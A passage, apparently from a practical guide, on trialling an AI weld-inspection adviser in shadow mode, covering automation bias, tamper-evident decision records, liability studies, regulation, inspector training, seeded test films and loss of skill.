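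In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a culprit's face with possible matches. They thought a candidate looked more like the culprit when they believed the software had given that candidate a high similarity score, even though the scores were random. Similarly, an inspector who looks at a film again after learning that the AI flagged it may see a defect only because of the flag.

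### When a decision may change

For this reason, the inspector who has seen the adviser's result shouldn't settle whether it was right. That inspector can ask for a second reading, but another qualified inspector, who has seen neither the result nor the first decision, should do it. If the two inspectors disagree, the yard X-rays the weld again or tests it with ultrasound, as it would for any disputed reading.

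A revision must then be based on evidence that another person could check without the adviser, such as a feature on a repeat film, an ultrasound measurement or a corrected drawing. The second inspector signs the revision. The first inspector may personally correct only clerical errors, such as an entry under the wrong film number.

Disagreement from the adviser is a good reason to look at a weld again. If the adviser's errors are independent of the inspectors', an accepted weld that it flags has about a one in 28 chance of being defective, compared with one in 486 for accepted welds in general. The flagged weld is still probably sound, so the flag is a poor reason to reject it. Rejecting welds because of a flag would also take the adviser out of shadow mode.

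*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for using a second person. It analyses ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its correct answers only 34% of the time and kept their own correct answers 80% of the time.

Berger and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. That person agreed with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the gain outweighed the loss, and accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher than when people took advice directly. Their method counts the AI's answer as a vote, so the AI and the second person can outvote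 the first. A shadow trial can't allow that, so a repeat film or another test has to settle disagreements at the yard.

The yard has two kinds of disagreement to consider. The table assumes that the second inspector is as accurate as the first. It also assumes, optimistically, that all the readers' errors are independent.

| First inspector | Adviser | Films a month | Defective welds among them | Likely outcome of the second reading |
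|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Flags | 101 | 4 | Reports a defect on about 4 films, 3 of them correctly |
| Rejects | Clears | 23 | 4 | Reports no defect on about 19 films |

Following up the first kind takes about four repeat tests a month and catches around three defective welds. The second kind is more dangerous. If the second inspector's reading were enough to withdraw a rejection, the yard would avoid about 19 unnecessary repairs a month, but about once every three months it would also release a defective weld that the routine process would have stopped. During shadow mode, a disagreement with the adviser should therefore prompt a second look only at accepted welds. A fabricator who thinks a rejection is wrong can still challenge it in the usual way.

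Software should send the films to the second inspector automatically, because inspectors who stick to their first answers will rarely ask for a second reading. It should mix in an equal number of accepted films that the adviser cleared, as in the hidden stage's review of critical welds. This makes about 200 extra readings a month. A yard that finds this too many can limit the follow-up to critical welds, which makes about 20 readings a month. The trial plan should state that flags affect which welds get a second reading.

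### One disputed weld

An inspector reads the film of a pipe weld and notices a faint line, 8 mm long, at 310 mm along the seam. It has sharp edges and looks like a scratch from film processing. The inspector accepts the weld, describes the line and its position, gives a confidence of 70%, and signs.

The adviser's results appear at the end of the shift. The adviser has flagged a possible lack of fusion at 310 mm, where the weld metal may not have bonded. The inspector looks again, and the edges of the line now seem softer. They could have been soft all along, or the flag may have changed how the inspector sees them. The inspector doesn't change the decision but asks for a fresh look, so the weld stays in the yard overnight.

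On Wednesday a second inspector reads the film in a batch of others. The film is unmarked, and nothing shows which films the adviser flagged. This inspector also notes a line at 310 mm but records it as a possible lack of fusion. The two readings differ, so the yard X-rays the weld again. A scratch on the first film would not show up on the new one, but the line appears there in the same place.

The second inspector opens a marked revision and rejects the weld, entering the reason as "Linear indication at 310 mm on two exposures, 8 mm long, exceeds limit." A separate field records that the adviser's flag prompted the review. The yard needs both entries. Leaving out the flag would hide the adviser's part in the decision, as American police files have left out the use of facial recognition. If the flag were entered as the reason, the rejection would appear to rest on an unproven system.

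Tuesday's acceptance stays in the file. When the trial team compares the readings, it counts the defect as missed by the first inspector and detected by the adviser. If the fabricator disputes the cost of the repair, the yard can hand over two films that any qualified person can read.

The case could have ended differently at two points. If the second inspector had seen nothing wrong, the acceptance would have stood, and the flag would have stayed in the trial log until the reference result arrived. If the new film had not shown the line, the yard would have confirmed the scratch and released the weld.

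### When there is no time to decide first

A controller with two aircraft converging can't stop to write down reasons and a confidence level, and neither can a plant operator dealing with a sudden loss of pressure. People can commit to a one-word answer within seconds, as the West Point cadets did when identifying aircraft, but such an answer records little about their reasoning. The operator would also see the AI's result in the middle of the event, when they are most tempted to accept it and have the least time to weigh it.

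In urgent work, it is safer to hide the adviser's result until the event is over. Holmberg and colleagues suggest that a high level of automation may be acceptable and useful in time-critical settings. That could be true of a proven system, but an adviser in shadow mode has not yet been shown to be reliable.

The trial plan should define the end of each event by a routine action that anyone can verify. An air traffic event might end when the aircraft leaves the controller's sector, and a hospital emergency when the team has handed over the patient and signed the notes. The operator then writes down what they decided and why before opening the adviser's result. An account written from memory by someone who knows how things turned out is weaker evidence than an entry made at the time, so the trial team should read it alongside radio recordings or instrument logs.

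Managers should also decide in advance which types of work count as urgent. If operators decide case by case, the difficult cases will tend to end up in the urgent group, and the trial will lose its best record of how people handle them. The system should not have a button that reveals a result early in an emergency, since people would press it just when the result was most likely to sway them. If staff believe that hiding the results is putting lives at risk, they should raise this with whoever can approve the adviser for real use.

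## Keeping records that show what the decision rested on

A good record lets someone who wasn't there work out, years later, what the operator knew when making the decision. The yard could settle the dispute over the weld with the faint line because it still had both inspectors' readings, both films and the time of each entry. If the first inspector had been able to edit Tuesday's acceptance after seeing the flag, the file might now describe a line that looked suspicious from the start, and the inspector might sincerely remember it that way.

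### The record, field by field

This is the record for that weld, here given the invented number 4471.

| Field | Entry for weld 4471 | Who or what enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Weld 4471, film 1 | Routine software |
| Evidence consulted | Film, drawing, acceptance limits | Inspector |
| Judgement | Accept, 70% confident | Inspector |
| Reasons | Line 8 mm long at 310 mm, sharp edges, probably a processing scratch. Nothing else seen | Inspector |
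| Time locked | Tuesday, 10:42 | Routine software |
| Adviser version | Model 3.1, with its alarm threshold | Trial software |
| Result | Flag at 310 mm, possible lack of fusion, produced Tuesday, 09:15 | Trial software |
| First viewed, and by whom | Tuesday, 17:00, first inspector | Trial software |
| Revision | Thursday, 11:20: reject, with new reasons and what prompted the review | Second inspector, with the prompt filled in by software |

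The first five fields and the revision go in the decision file, which is the weld's permanent inspection record. The other three go in the trial log, which inspectors can't open.

The yard needs a record of the adviser's version because it can't recover a missing result by running the film again. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In AuntMinnie's article *CAD marks to save or not to save*, Kolb warns that different versions of CAD may give different results. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists the model version among the key documents for any system in use.

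The "first viewed" field has to cover everyone who opens a result, including engineers and supervisors, because any of them could pass it on. If nobody has opened the result, the software should enter "not viewed" so that an empty field always means a fault. The software can't detect when someone shares a result in conversation, so the trial team has to add any leak that staff report.

### Proving the order of events

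If one engineer administers both the inspectors' entries and the adviser's results, that engineer could backdate an entry or change a clearance to a flag after a weld fails, and nobody else could tell. The yard can prevent this by keeping separate logs for decisions, results and viewings, each with its own administrator. The logs should be append-only, meaning software can add lines but nobody can change or delete them. Each line should also include a short code calculated from the line before it, so that removing or inserting a line would invalidate every later code.

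The short code is called a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make two files that share a string.

A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service. The yard sends a hash of the file, and the service returns it with the time and a digital signature. The service never receives the file itself, but anyone who has the file can later confirm that it existed by that time.

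A hash can also fix the adviser's result without revealing it, which cryptographers call a commitment. Hashing the word "flagged" on its own would hide nothing, because an inspector could hash both "flagged" and "cleared" and see which string matched. The trial software therefore adds a long random number:

code = *H*(random number + weld number + adviser version + result)

Here *H* is the hash function, and the plus signs mean joining the items end to end. The steps for weld 4471 are as follows.

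1. **09:15.** The adviser flags the film. The trial software draws a random number, calculates a code that begins 7c1e, and sends the code for a timestamp. The code goes in the decision file, while the result and the random number stay in the trial log.
2. **10:42.** The inspector signs. The software hashes the signed entry and sends that hash for a timestamp too.
3. **17:00.** The trial software releases the result and the random number, and adds a line to the viewing log. This line includes the hash of the signed entry, so it can't be older than the entry.
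4. **Months later.** An auditor joins the four items, applies the hash function and gets the same string beginning 7c1e. If anyone had changed "flagged" to "cleared", the strings would differ.

The auditor now has proof that the result existed by 09:15 and the acceptance by 10:42, and that nobody has altered either since. The codes can't show whether the inspector heard the result from somebody with access to the trial log. They also can't stop the trial team from committing to both possible results for one film and later revealing whichever turned out to be right. The team should therefore make one numbered commitment per film, and the auditor should ask about any extra or unopened ones.

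A small site can get much of this protection by emailing the latest code from each log to an outside auditor every evening. The auditor can then detect later changes to that day's entries, though the email doesn't independently prove their order within the day.

### Whether the decision file may cite the adviser

Inspectors still write their own reasons, so the yard needs a rule about mentioning the adviser. It can ban inspectors from citing the adviser in decision files, or have software attach every result from the adviser, including those that disagree with the decision. Radiologists have faced a similar choice for years without settling it. The American College of Radiology asks practices to consider whether radiologists should report the AI's output and whether they agree with it, and notes that some states may require them to report the output. ACR Bulletin, the college's magazine,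 has asked whether results that a radiologist considers wrong should be stored in the medical record at all.

Banning mention of the adviser keeps the recorded reasons focused on the weld. It also rules out the simplest kind of post-hoc justification, and the yard can check for breaches by searching its files for words such as "AI" and "adviser". But an inspector can avoid detection by writing "second check also clear", much as American police officers have referred to "investigative databases" when they meant facial recognition, or by making the claim in an email to the fabricator, which the search won't cover. The more serious objection is that an inspector who relied on the adviser's result would have to leave it out, so the file would hide the adviser's influence.

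If results are attached automatically, nobody can choose which ones to include. Of the month's 1,944 acceptances, 1,843 would carry a clearance and 101 a flag. However, the yard can't attach readable results during the hidden stage, and afterwards the 1,843 clearances would look like second readings that the yard had relied on. Inspectors could delay signing until the result appeared, or have a film rescanned until the adviser's result matched their own. They could also write "see attached" only when the result helped them. The lock times and a log of every run would expose the delays and repeat scans, but only a rule about wording would prevent the selective use of "see attached".

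The commitment code lets the yard combine the two rules. Every decision file contains the code and a standard sentence saying that an adviser was on trial and that inspectors were not allowed to use its results. Inspectors may not cite a result as a reason. Someone who reads only the decision file can't tell what the adviser found, but the trial log keeps every result, and an auditor can open the one for any weld and confirm that it is genuine.

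This combination needs two exceptions to keep the record accurate. The software should record when a flag has prompted a second reading, and inspectors who learn a result before signing should note it. During the hidden stage, both notes should go in the trial log, because a note in the decision file could reveal the result to other inspectors.

| Situation | Acceptable entry | Unacceptable entry |
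|---|---|---|
| The inspector accepts a weld | "Accept. Full length read. Line 8 mm long at 310 mm, sharp edges, judged a processing scratch." | "No actionable defect. AI adviser also clear." |
| The second inspector rejects it after a review | "Reject. Linear indication at 310 mm on two exposures, 8 mm long, exceeds limit." Separate field: "Second reading prompted by adviser's flag." | "Reject. AI found lack of fusion, confirmed on review." |
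| The inspector saw the result too early | "Accept, nothing seen. I saw the adviser's result before signing. Please arrange a fresh reading." | "Accept, nothing seen." |

The last unacceptable entry may be true word for word, but it leaves out the fact that a reader most needs.

If the yard shows the adviser's marks on a film after the inspector has signed, it should put them on a layer that readers can switch off. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, recommends this for trainees because marks that are a permanent part of the image can't be "unseen".

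### How mock jurors judge a missed flag

A complete log will contain flags on welds that inspectors accepted, and some of those welds may later fail. Experiments in radiology suggest how outsiders might react. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the full results of the 2025 study by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues. In the study, 652 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 read about a missed cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient, meaning they thought the radiologist had not met the duty of care.

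| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its clearances are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, a correct flag from the AI added about 17 percentage points to the share of people who sided against the radiologist. That increase disappeared when people learned that half of such flags are wrong, but the same information made much less difference in the cancer case. Bernstein told Brown University that the increase might occur because people think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect".

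An AI that had also missed the abnormality did not significantly help the radiologist until participants learned that only 1% of its clearances were wrong. An inspector might therefore benefit from citing a clearance together with a low error rate. But a low rate can mislead when defects are rare. About 0.2% of the yard adviser's clearances are wrong, but even an adviser that cleared every film would be wrong only 2% of the time.

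In the follow-up experiment, people judged a radiologist more leniently for reading the scan both before and after the AI's flag, which supports deciding first. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 52.9% sided against the radiologist who read the scan twice, close to the 56.3% who sided against a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment. The study can't show whether it helped that one reading came before the flag or simply that there were two.

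### Using a shadow result in hindsight

None of these experiments covers a person who never saw the flag. An inspector in the hidden stage is in the same position as a radiologist with no AI, so a fair assessor would judge the inspector by the ordinary standard for reading films. American negligence law seems to support this. Selbst (2020) explains in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that the law still holds people who use a decision-assistance tool to a duty of reasonable care, but the hidden-stage inspector has not used the tool.

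However, jurors may find it hard to ignore the flag. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once lay jurors can see an abnormality somebody has pointed out, they are reluctant to excuse the expert who missed it. Hayden Schill and colleagues, in Health Imaging's *'Visual hindsight bias'*, say that knowing what an image contains seems to change how people see it as well as how they judge it. A log entry that reads "310 mm, possible lack of fusion" would show jurors exactly where to look.

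A claimant could therefore probably use shadow results in much the same way as ordinary AI flags. The yard may be more exposed to a claim than the inspector, because it had the warning. Its best defence is to show the whole record, including proof that the inspector couldn't see the flag and that about 97 of the 101 flags on accepted welds each month were false.

The mock-juror findings are a limited guide to real cases. The participants were members of the public who read a short story, whereas in England a judge would decide almost any negligence claim without a jury. In the story used in the chemotherapy experiment by Tacconelli and colleagues, the hospital used the AI routinely. People might give less weight to a system that was still being tested.

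### Disclosure and retention

Fear of lawsuits may tempt an organisation to keep no results. AuntMinnie's *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* reports an older survey of mammographers, in which 23% generally archived computer-aided detection (CAD) output and 72% rarely or never did. In the same survey, 81% said they worried that archived results could lead to more lawsuits or greater liability.

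This worry has a real basis. Watts, a trade columnist, points out that if hospitals stored every CAD mark, a cancer would eventually appear where the software had once marked. The patient's lawyers could then obtain the old mark, a problem he calls "discoverability of a non-error that looks like malpractice". The yard's adviser puts about 1,160 false flags a year on welds that inspectors accept, and one of those welds might later crack near the flag for an unrelated reason.

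Deleting the log would remove those flags, but also the error rates that put them in context and the proof that inspectors couldn't see the flags. Deleting only the disagreements would look like concealment. In many countries, it is unlawful to destroy relevant records once a claim is likely. The yard should therefore set one retention period before the trial starts, apply it equally to agreements and disagreements, and suspend deletion when a dispute begins. The simplest choice is to keep the log for as long as the decision files.

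The yard should also tell customers and insurers about the trial at the start, and explain which flags anyone will follow up. A customer who first hears about the log from a lawyer will probably assume the yard was hiding it. If the yard has to disclose a result, it should supply the full record for that weld with the adviser's error rates. The Royal College of Radiologists similarly wants AI results to be accompanied by a declaration of the software's accuracy.

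If the trial team runs an improved adviser on old films, some of the newly flagged welds will already be in service. ACR Bulletin asks whether hospitals that do this with old scans should contact patients about new findings. Before running the software, the team should decide who will check the flags.

### Protecting staff who disagree with the adviser

Managers could also easily use the log to rank inspectors by how often they disagree with the adviser. But in the yard's trial, inspectors are right about 96% of the time when they accept a weld that the adviser flags. AuntMinnieEurope's *What's the follow-up when radiologists reject AI findings?* quotes the suggestion that if one radiologist is the only one who keeps disagreeing with the AI, "maybe you have a problem with that radiologist". That might be true when the AI is a proven system.

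Small numbers make such rankings even less reliable. If ten equally good inspectors each accept an average of about ten flagged welds a month, chance alone will typically put one of them near five and another near fifteen. A manager who questioned the inspector with fifteen would be responding to luck, and the others would learn to reject more welds.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that this kind of fear can stop operators from overriding a system.

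The trial plan should therefore forbid using disagreement with the adviser in decisions about appraisals, pay or discipline. The log can identify inspectors by code, and someone outside their line of management can hold the key. Inspectors should be able to see their own records and add comments, but not change the original entries. If a reference result shows that an inspector missed a defect, the yard can deal with that under its normal quality procedures, as it would have without the adviser. The protection shouldn't cover deliberate falsification.

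### What the EU AI Act requires

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires systems it classes as "high-risk" to record events automatically, and the organisations using them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard its output and must remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products or used as their safety components.

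Running a system in shadow mode does not automatically put it outside the Act. The 2024 text exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Developers who test a listed high-risk system that way need an approved plan and must finish within six months, extendable by another six. The yard could fit its 180-defect test into that time, but a site with two defects a month could not. An organisation trying out a product that is already on sale is probably using it in the ordinary sense, even if nobody acts on the results.

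A weld-reading adviser in a fabrication yard may not be on the high-risk list. But the list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so a yard that set up the adviser to score its inspectors could bring it within the Act.

### Data protection and meaningful human involvement

European data-protection law restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This matters more for shadow trials involving patients or benefit claimants than for those involving welds. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

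The EDPS describes human oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves decisions and is more than a formality. It advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. It gives the example of police in Durham, who had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending. The EDPS says its paper is not a legal interpretation.

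The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, says in its guidance that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation.

These restrictions should not apply in a hidden stage, because a person decides without any input from the adviser. In a visible stage, the organisation may have to show that operators were not simply following the adviser's results, and its best evidence is the entries locked before those results were shown. Ordinary data-protection duties apply in both stages because the logs hold personal data about inspectors or patients.

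### What nuclear regulators expect

British nuclear regulation sets goals and largely lets companies decide how to meet them, so it doesn't prescribe how to record a shadow trial. In its 2026 report, ONR states that the company responsible for the installation remains legally accountable, even if a supplier provides the AI. It wants people and AI to have clearly defined roles and decision limits, and suppliers to make updates traceable. ONR also cites a 2024 paper by the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators, whose principles include documenting the argument that an AI system is safe.

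ONR and the Environment Agency's 2023 report, *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, mentions parallel running as a possible way to understand an AI system's performance. It adds that all current operating arrangements remain relevant when a site uses AI. It also calls for hazard analyses to consider unintended consequences such as "overreporting of positive outcomes", which could include files that mention the adviser only when it agreed with the decision. The report is not a formal regulatory position.

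Ofgem, the British energy regulator, reached similar conclusions in July 2026. *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a summary by the trade body AMO, reports that people and organisations must remain accountable for decisions, and that staff should be able to understand, challenge and audit an AI's recommendations.

These expectations mostly concern AI that contributes to decisions. In a shadow trial, the routine inspection must still meet its existing standard without help from the adviser. An assessor can test this by covering every entry about the adviser in a sample of decision files and asking a qualified inspector whether the remaining reasons support each decision.

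## Training and supervising the people involved

Locked entries and sealed results preserve what an inspector decided, but they don't help anyone read a film well. The visible stage also depends on telling inspectors not to rely on the adviser, and Skitka's experiments showed how weak such instructions can be. The yard therefore has to train its inspectors before showing them any results. The best training material comes from the hidden stage, which gives the trial team months of the adviser's real mistakes on the yard's own films.

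### What inspectors need to know before they see a result

| Subject | What the yard tells its inspectors |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which weld types and materials the developers trained the adviser on, and which it has never processed |
| Typical errors | It often flags processing scratches, and it misses faint lines on dark films |
| Wrong flags | Of the 134 films it flags in a month, 98 show sound welds. When it flags a weld that an inspector has accepted, it is wrong 97 times in 101 |
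| Wrong clearances | It clears 4 of the month's 40 defective welds |
| Standing | Nobody may accept or reject a weld because of a result. A flag can only lead to a fresh reading by someone else |

The trainer should first tell inspectors that the adviser clears one defective weld in ten. The yard could also express the wrong clearances as one defect in about 470 cleared films, which is equally true but gives a busy inspector a reason to skim cleared films. The trainer should give that figure to anyone who asks.

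Examples help people remember the numbers. In the sonar experiment in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, the experimenter introduced a mine-detecting system by showing people one image of each outcome: a mine it found, a mine it missed, a clear seabed it passed and a false alarm. A trainer at the yard could do the same with four films.

This knowledge goes out of date when the software changes. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), recommends that developers train operators in a system's capabilities, limits and behaviour, and retrain them at every update. HFES also wants evidence that the training works on people new to the system. The trial's count of cases already restarts with each new version of the adviser, so the yard can schedule the retraining for the same date.

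### Warning people compared with letting them see it fail

A trainer could warn inspectors that the adviser makes mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested what experiencing an aid's mistakes during training adds to such a warning. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults that occurred in training, while the other half trained with an aid that made no mistakes.

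In the test that followed, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been given the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. The second group had been checking more often while no alarm was showing, taking about 19 readings a minute compared with 14.

When the aid missed another fault, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it too, so the gap had almost disappeared. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the second had learned in training. At a weld yard, an inspector would learn the same lesson only after missing a defective weld, and only if someone later found the defect.

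For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Practice made no difference here, because the students had practised only with missed faults. Bahner and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier experiment. Students who had trained with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was reporting no fault. A yard that trains its inspectors only on false flags should therefore expect no improvement in how they treat clearances.

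These experiments are small, and the percentages for missed faults come from only about ten students per group. The students were tested on the day they trained, so the results can't show how long the benefit lasts. But Stein reaches the same conclusion from aviation research, where training works better if it includes deliberate failures. Stein also describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false alert, but then did so in a simulator. A warning probably would not have helped them, because they already had the right intention.

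Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated. Skitka's fuller briefing cut errors of commission by about a third but did not change errors of omission, while Bahner's practice reduced errors of omission but not errors of commission. Training is worthwhile, but the yard still needs the decide-first rule.

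A practice session at the yard might use 40 old films with reference results. The adviser is right on 28, wrongly flags six and wrongly clears six. Inspectors record their own reading of each film, see the adviser's result, and then see the reference result. For each of the adviser's errors, the trainer points out what on the film probably caused it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which giving people reasons why an AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than the usual explanations supporting its advice.

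The training session needs far more adviser errors than ordinary work provides, since an inspector could read cleared films for weeks without seeing one that was wrongly cleared. It also needs plenty of correct results, or inspectors will learn to contradict the adviser by reflex. At the end, the trainer should tell inspectors how much rarer wrong clearances are in real work.

### Seeded cases as a way of keeping attention

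The effects of training fade, and inspectors can still relax because the adviser is there, even when its results are hidden. Seeded cases give them a continuing reason to look. The idea predates airport security. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection, but airports have used it on the largest scale.

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags, almost none of which contain a bomb or a gun. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the inserted image. In the European Union, screeners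 who find too few of the inserted threats must retrain and pass an exam before they resume work.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

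This is good evidence that seeded cases measure something real. It is much weaker evidence that they keep people attentive, because every screener in the study saw them, which left no comparison group. The claim that they keep people attentive rests on the laboratory finding about rare targets and on the motivating effect of regular feedback.

If the yard adds 40 seeded films with defects to its monthly 2,000, the share of films with something to find rises from 2% to almost 4%. That may be enough to affect how inspectors look, but it is too few to rank them. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the proportion of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. They needed roughly 100 tests per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which they consider adequate for a first indication, and they recommend at least 0.8 if the scores have consequences for staff.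 For other numbers of tests they used this formula:

*r*₂ = *k r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ is the known reliability and *k* is the new number of tests divided by the old. If the yard has ten inspectors, each reads about 24 seeded films in six months, so *k* is 0.24 and the reliability is 0.36. Chance would then account for almost two thirds of the spread between inspectors. The calculation assumes that inspectors differ from one another about as much as screeners do. Even if that is only roughly true, the reliability is low enough that the yard should use the results for feedback and never for discipline.

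Inspectors may also learn to recognise the tests. Average scores at the airport in Buser's study rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had grown used to the same images. As scores approached the maximum, the airport needed about twice as many tests to measure differences between its screeners.

Some projected threats look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from an airport and judged that 34% contained a visible fault or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for trays of loose items and 8% for bags.

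The effect on scores seems to be small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment with 83 screeners, in which threats lying at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to spot. Correcting the angles would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. Easy backgrounds mattered more, since the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower without the simplest images. A yard that adds obvious cracks to clean films will therefore get too high a score even if nobody recognises the tests.

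Feedback on the tests can also mislead inspectors. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test threat. An inspector could similarly doubt a real defect after learning that the film was not seeded. The yard can avoid this by revealing the tests at the end of the shift, after inspectors have signed all their entries.

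### Keeping tests out of the live process

In April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb. The image was a test, and Schneier (2006) explains in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* that the software should have flashed "This is a test" after a short delay, but the message never appeared. Staff searched the bags by hand for an object that did not exist, then evacuated the airport. Checkpoints closed for about two hours, and the disruption affected at least 120 flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A ‘Suspicious Image’ Disrupts Atlanta Airport*.

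The Atlanta staff were right to treat an unlabelled threat as real. The opposite fault would be worse, because an inspector will dismiss a real defect that the software labels as a test. The yard therefore shouldn't depend on a single on-screen message. Four precautions would make either fault unlikely to do harm.

- Each seeded film is a complete old film with an invented weld number in the usual format. Nobody draws a false defect on the film of a current weld.
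- The release system rejects any number that doesn't belong to a weld in the yard, so a decision about a seeded film can't release a component or send one for repair.
- Two people check the number against a sealed list before anyone sets a rejection aside as a test. Until they have done so, the yard treats the defect as real.
- At the end of each shift, the number of live decisions must equal the number of real films.

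Whole films suit a yard where inspectors read in a separate room and can't compare the film with the weld. They also avoid the artificial look of a pasted defect. The yard could occasionally run an equivalent of the covert test by putting a specimen weld with a known flaw through the ordinary X-ray process. Someone should engrave the specimen as scrap beforehand so that it can't leave the yard as a product.

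### Loss of skill

Operators who work with a good system for long enough may become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a study of four Polish centres that Budzyń and colleagues published in a Lancet journal in 2025. They looked only at procedures done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

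The study did not assign procedures to AI at random. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, and seasonal effects could have affected the results because the study compared three months on either side. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell in all four centres, though by very different amounts. Other measures did not fall. The doctors found cancer in 0.8% of patients before (six cases) and 1.2% after (eight cases), and in patients with at least one adenoma, the average number of advanced adenomas rose from 0.22 to 0.28. There were too few cancers to draw a conclusion from the difference.

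*Augmentation or erosion?*, published in 2026, found no study besides the Polish one with direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which reports a Norwegian trial, also calls the evidence scarce. The Polish result is a warning sign, but it comes from one specialty and does not justify quoting "six points" as the general loss from using AI.

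The doctors in Poland used the software's marks as they worked. A hidden stage shouldn't cause the same loss of skill, because inspectors still do the whole job without help. The decide-first rule gives some protection in the visible stage for the same reason. The danger is greater after adoption, when the yard starts to rely on the adviser and fewer films depend on inspectors alone. Stein expects this kind of skill decay in nuclear safety review and recommends periodic exercises by hand. ONR and the Environment Agency list loss of the skill base among the unintended consequences that a hazard analysis should cover.

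The yard can start unaided shifts during the trial. On one shift in five, chosen at random, it tells inspectors at the start that they will not see the adviser's results. Software can still send flagged films to the second inspector, so the yard loses no safety benefit. If the yard later adopts the adviser, it keeps these shifts and compares the inspectors' detection rate on them with the rate from the hidden stage. If that baseline covers many months, the yard could rule out the seasonal explanation that weakens the Polish study. No trial has shown how much unaided practice people need to keep a skill, so one shift in five is a guess that the yard should revise if the detection rate falls.

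### Who supervises the trial

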